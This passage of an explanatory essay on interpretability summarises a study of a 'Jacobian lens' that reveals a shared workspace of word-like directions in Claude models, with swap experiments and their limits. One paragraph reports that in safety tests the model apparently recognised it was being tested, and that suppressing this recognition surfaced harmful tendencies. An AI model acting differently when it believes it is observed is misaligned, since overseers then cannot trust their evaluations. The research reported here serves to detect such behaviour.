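
### The words Claude is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives more detailed figures for a related method. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain has many specialised processes, most of them unconscious, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared "workspace". The researchers looked for something with a similar function in Claude models and take no position on whether it involves subjective experience.

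Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. They calculate how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer would change the last layer's activations at the same position and every later one. They average this over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer).

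J is a matrix. Multiplying an activation by J, then converting the result into token scores as the model does at its last layer, gives a ranked list of words.

The averaging is designed to leave out much of the interaction with the context. Suppose a small increase in some activation raises the score for "spider" by four times the size of that increase in a quarter of contexts and has no effect in the others. The lens records only the average effect, which is 1 times the increase. It therefore summarises effects across contexts, which an attribution graph for a single prompt doesn't do, and experiments can show how well this summary predicts the model's behaviour.

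In one experiment, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the activations' components along the directions for "spider" and "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of swap in several larger tests:

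| Test | What they swapped | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| The model thinks of an item and names it | The direction for the item's name | 88% |
| Factual questions with an unspoken middle step | The direction for the middle step | 54% in Haiku 4.5, 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 |
| Different questions about the same thing, such as France's capital or language | The direction for that thing | 40%, or 53% at double strength |

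In the first test, success meant that the new item was among the model's top five answers. In the other two, the new answer had to come first.

The researchers also tested directions they had found without the lens, using a method similar to representation engineering. They recorded the activations after "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They divided each direction into a part that a few of the lens's word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part typically contained only 6–7% of the direction's variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time in the item-naming test. Swapping the remainder at the same strength worked only 5% of the time. So most of the variance in a direction found by comparing prompts may have little effect on the behaviour that researchers want to change.

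Other tasks hardly depended on these word directions. When a model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish". After the researchers swapped this for "French", the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the workspace matters for reporting and flexible reasoning, while much routine processing bypasses it.

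This comparison used only eight passages, although a similar one with eleven passages about line lengths showed the same pattern. The researchers also suggest that one could define a task as "automatic" if it doesn't need the workspace. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the workspace would then be true by definition. The evidence is stronger if people decide in advance which tasks count as automatic.

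The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly unreadable in about the first third of the layers. Swaps worked poorly for number words, perhaps because the model computes with small numbers elsewhere or represents them in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

### What these methods can predict

Studying behaviour alone is often the easiest way to predict what a model will do. If it has answered thousands of similar questions correctly, it will probably get the next one right. According to He and colleagues, interpretability researchers have neglected this kind of study, which includes finding out what a model can do and which patterns run through its behaviour. But such predictions are less reliable for new kinds of input, and they can fail badly if the model behaves differently during tests. Amodei compares testing a model for deception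 to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one.

Examining a model's internal representations can reveal things that behavioural tests miss, even without a full account of the mechanism. In some safety tests, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed these representations, the model sometimes showed harmful tendencies that it had not shown before.

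In the spider experiment, the researchers could predict the answer 6 because they knew how many legs an ant has and expected the model to know it too, not because the lens contained a rule that turns "ant" into 6. Predicting a model's answer this way is much like predicting what people will do from their beliefs and goals. It works best when people can already reason about the subject, and it is less useful when a model does something nobody would expect from the words in the lens.

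A weather forecast, by contrast, uses equations to get from one state to the next. The closest thing to such a law in the workspace study comes from the test that asked different questions about the same thing. The more strongly a concept was present before the swap, the more likely the swap was to succeed. Countries were strongly present and easy to swap, while number words were neither.

### Whether a direction describes the whole

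A direction in the activations combines many neurons but gives only one number for each input. Describing a network by directions therefore still divides it into parts, but the parts are different from neurons, as when "first neuron minus twice the second" is treated as a single feature of the exclusive-or network. Gurnee and colleagues themselves treat the lens's directions as a subset of the model's features, and Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as a kind of mechanistic interpretability.

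The top-down methods differ mainly in how they choose the parts. A sparse autoencoder learns directions that rebuild the activations efficiently, whereas representation engineering starts with a concept and the Jacobian lens starts with effects on the output. In every case, researchers still have to find out how the parts interact. For example, two steering directions may each work alone but interfere when used together, and measuring this takes the same four runs as measuring the interaction between two neurons.

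The workspace study makes one claim about how the whole network is organised, which is that many mechanisms exchange information through a small set of shared representations. Only about 25 of the lens's directions are meaningfully active at any one time. If most of the exchange between mechanisms went through them, the network would be close to nearly decomposable, and people could study each mechanism separately along with what it reads from the workspace and writes to it. But the workspace accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and the model didn't rely on the word "Spanish" in the workspace to continue its Spanish passages. Mechanisms may therefore also interact strongly outside the workspace, where the lens can't show those interactions.
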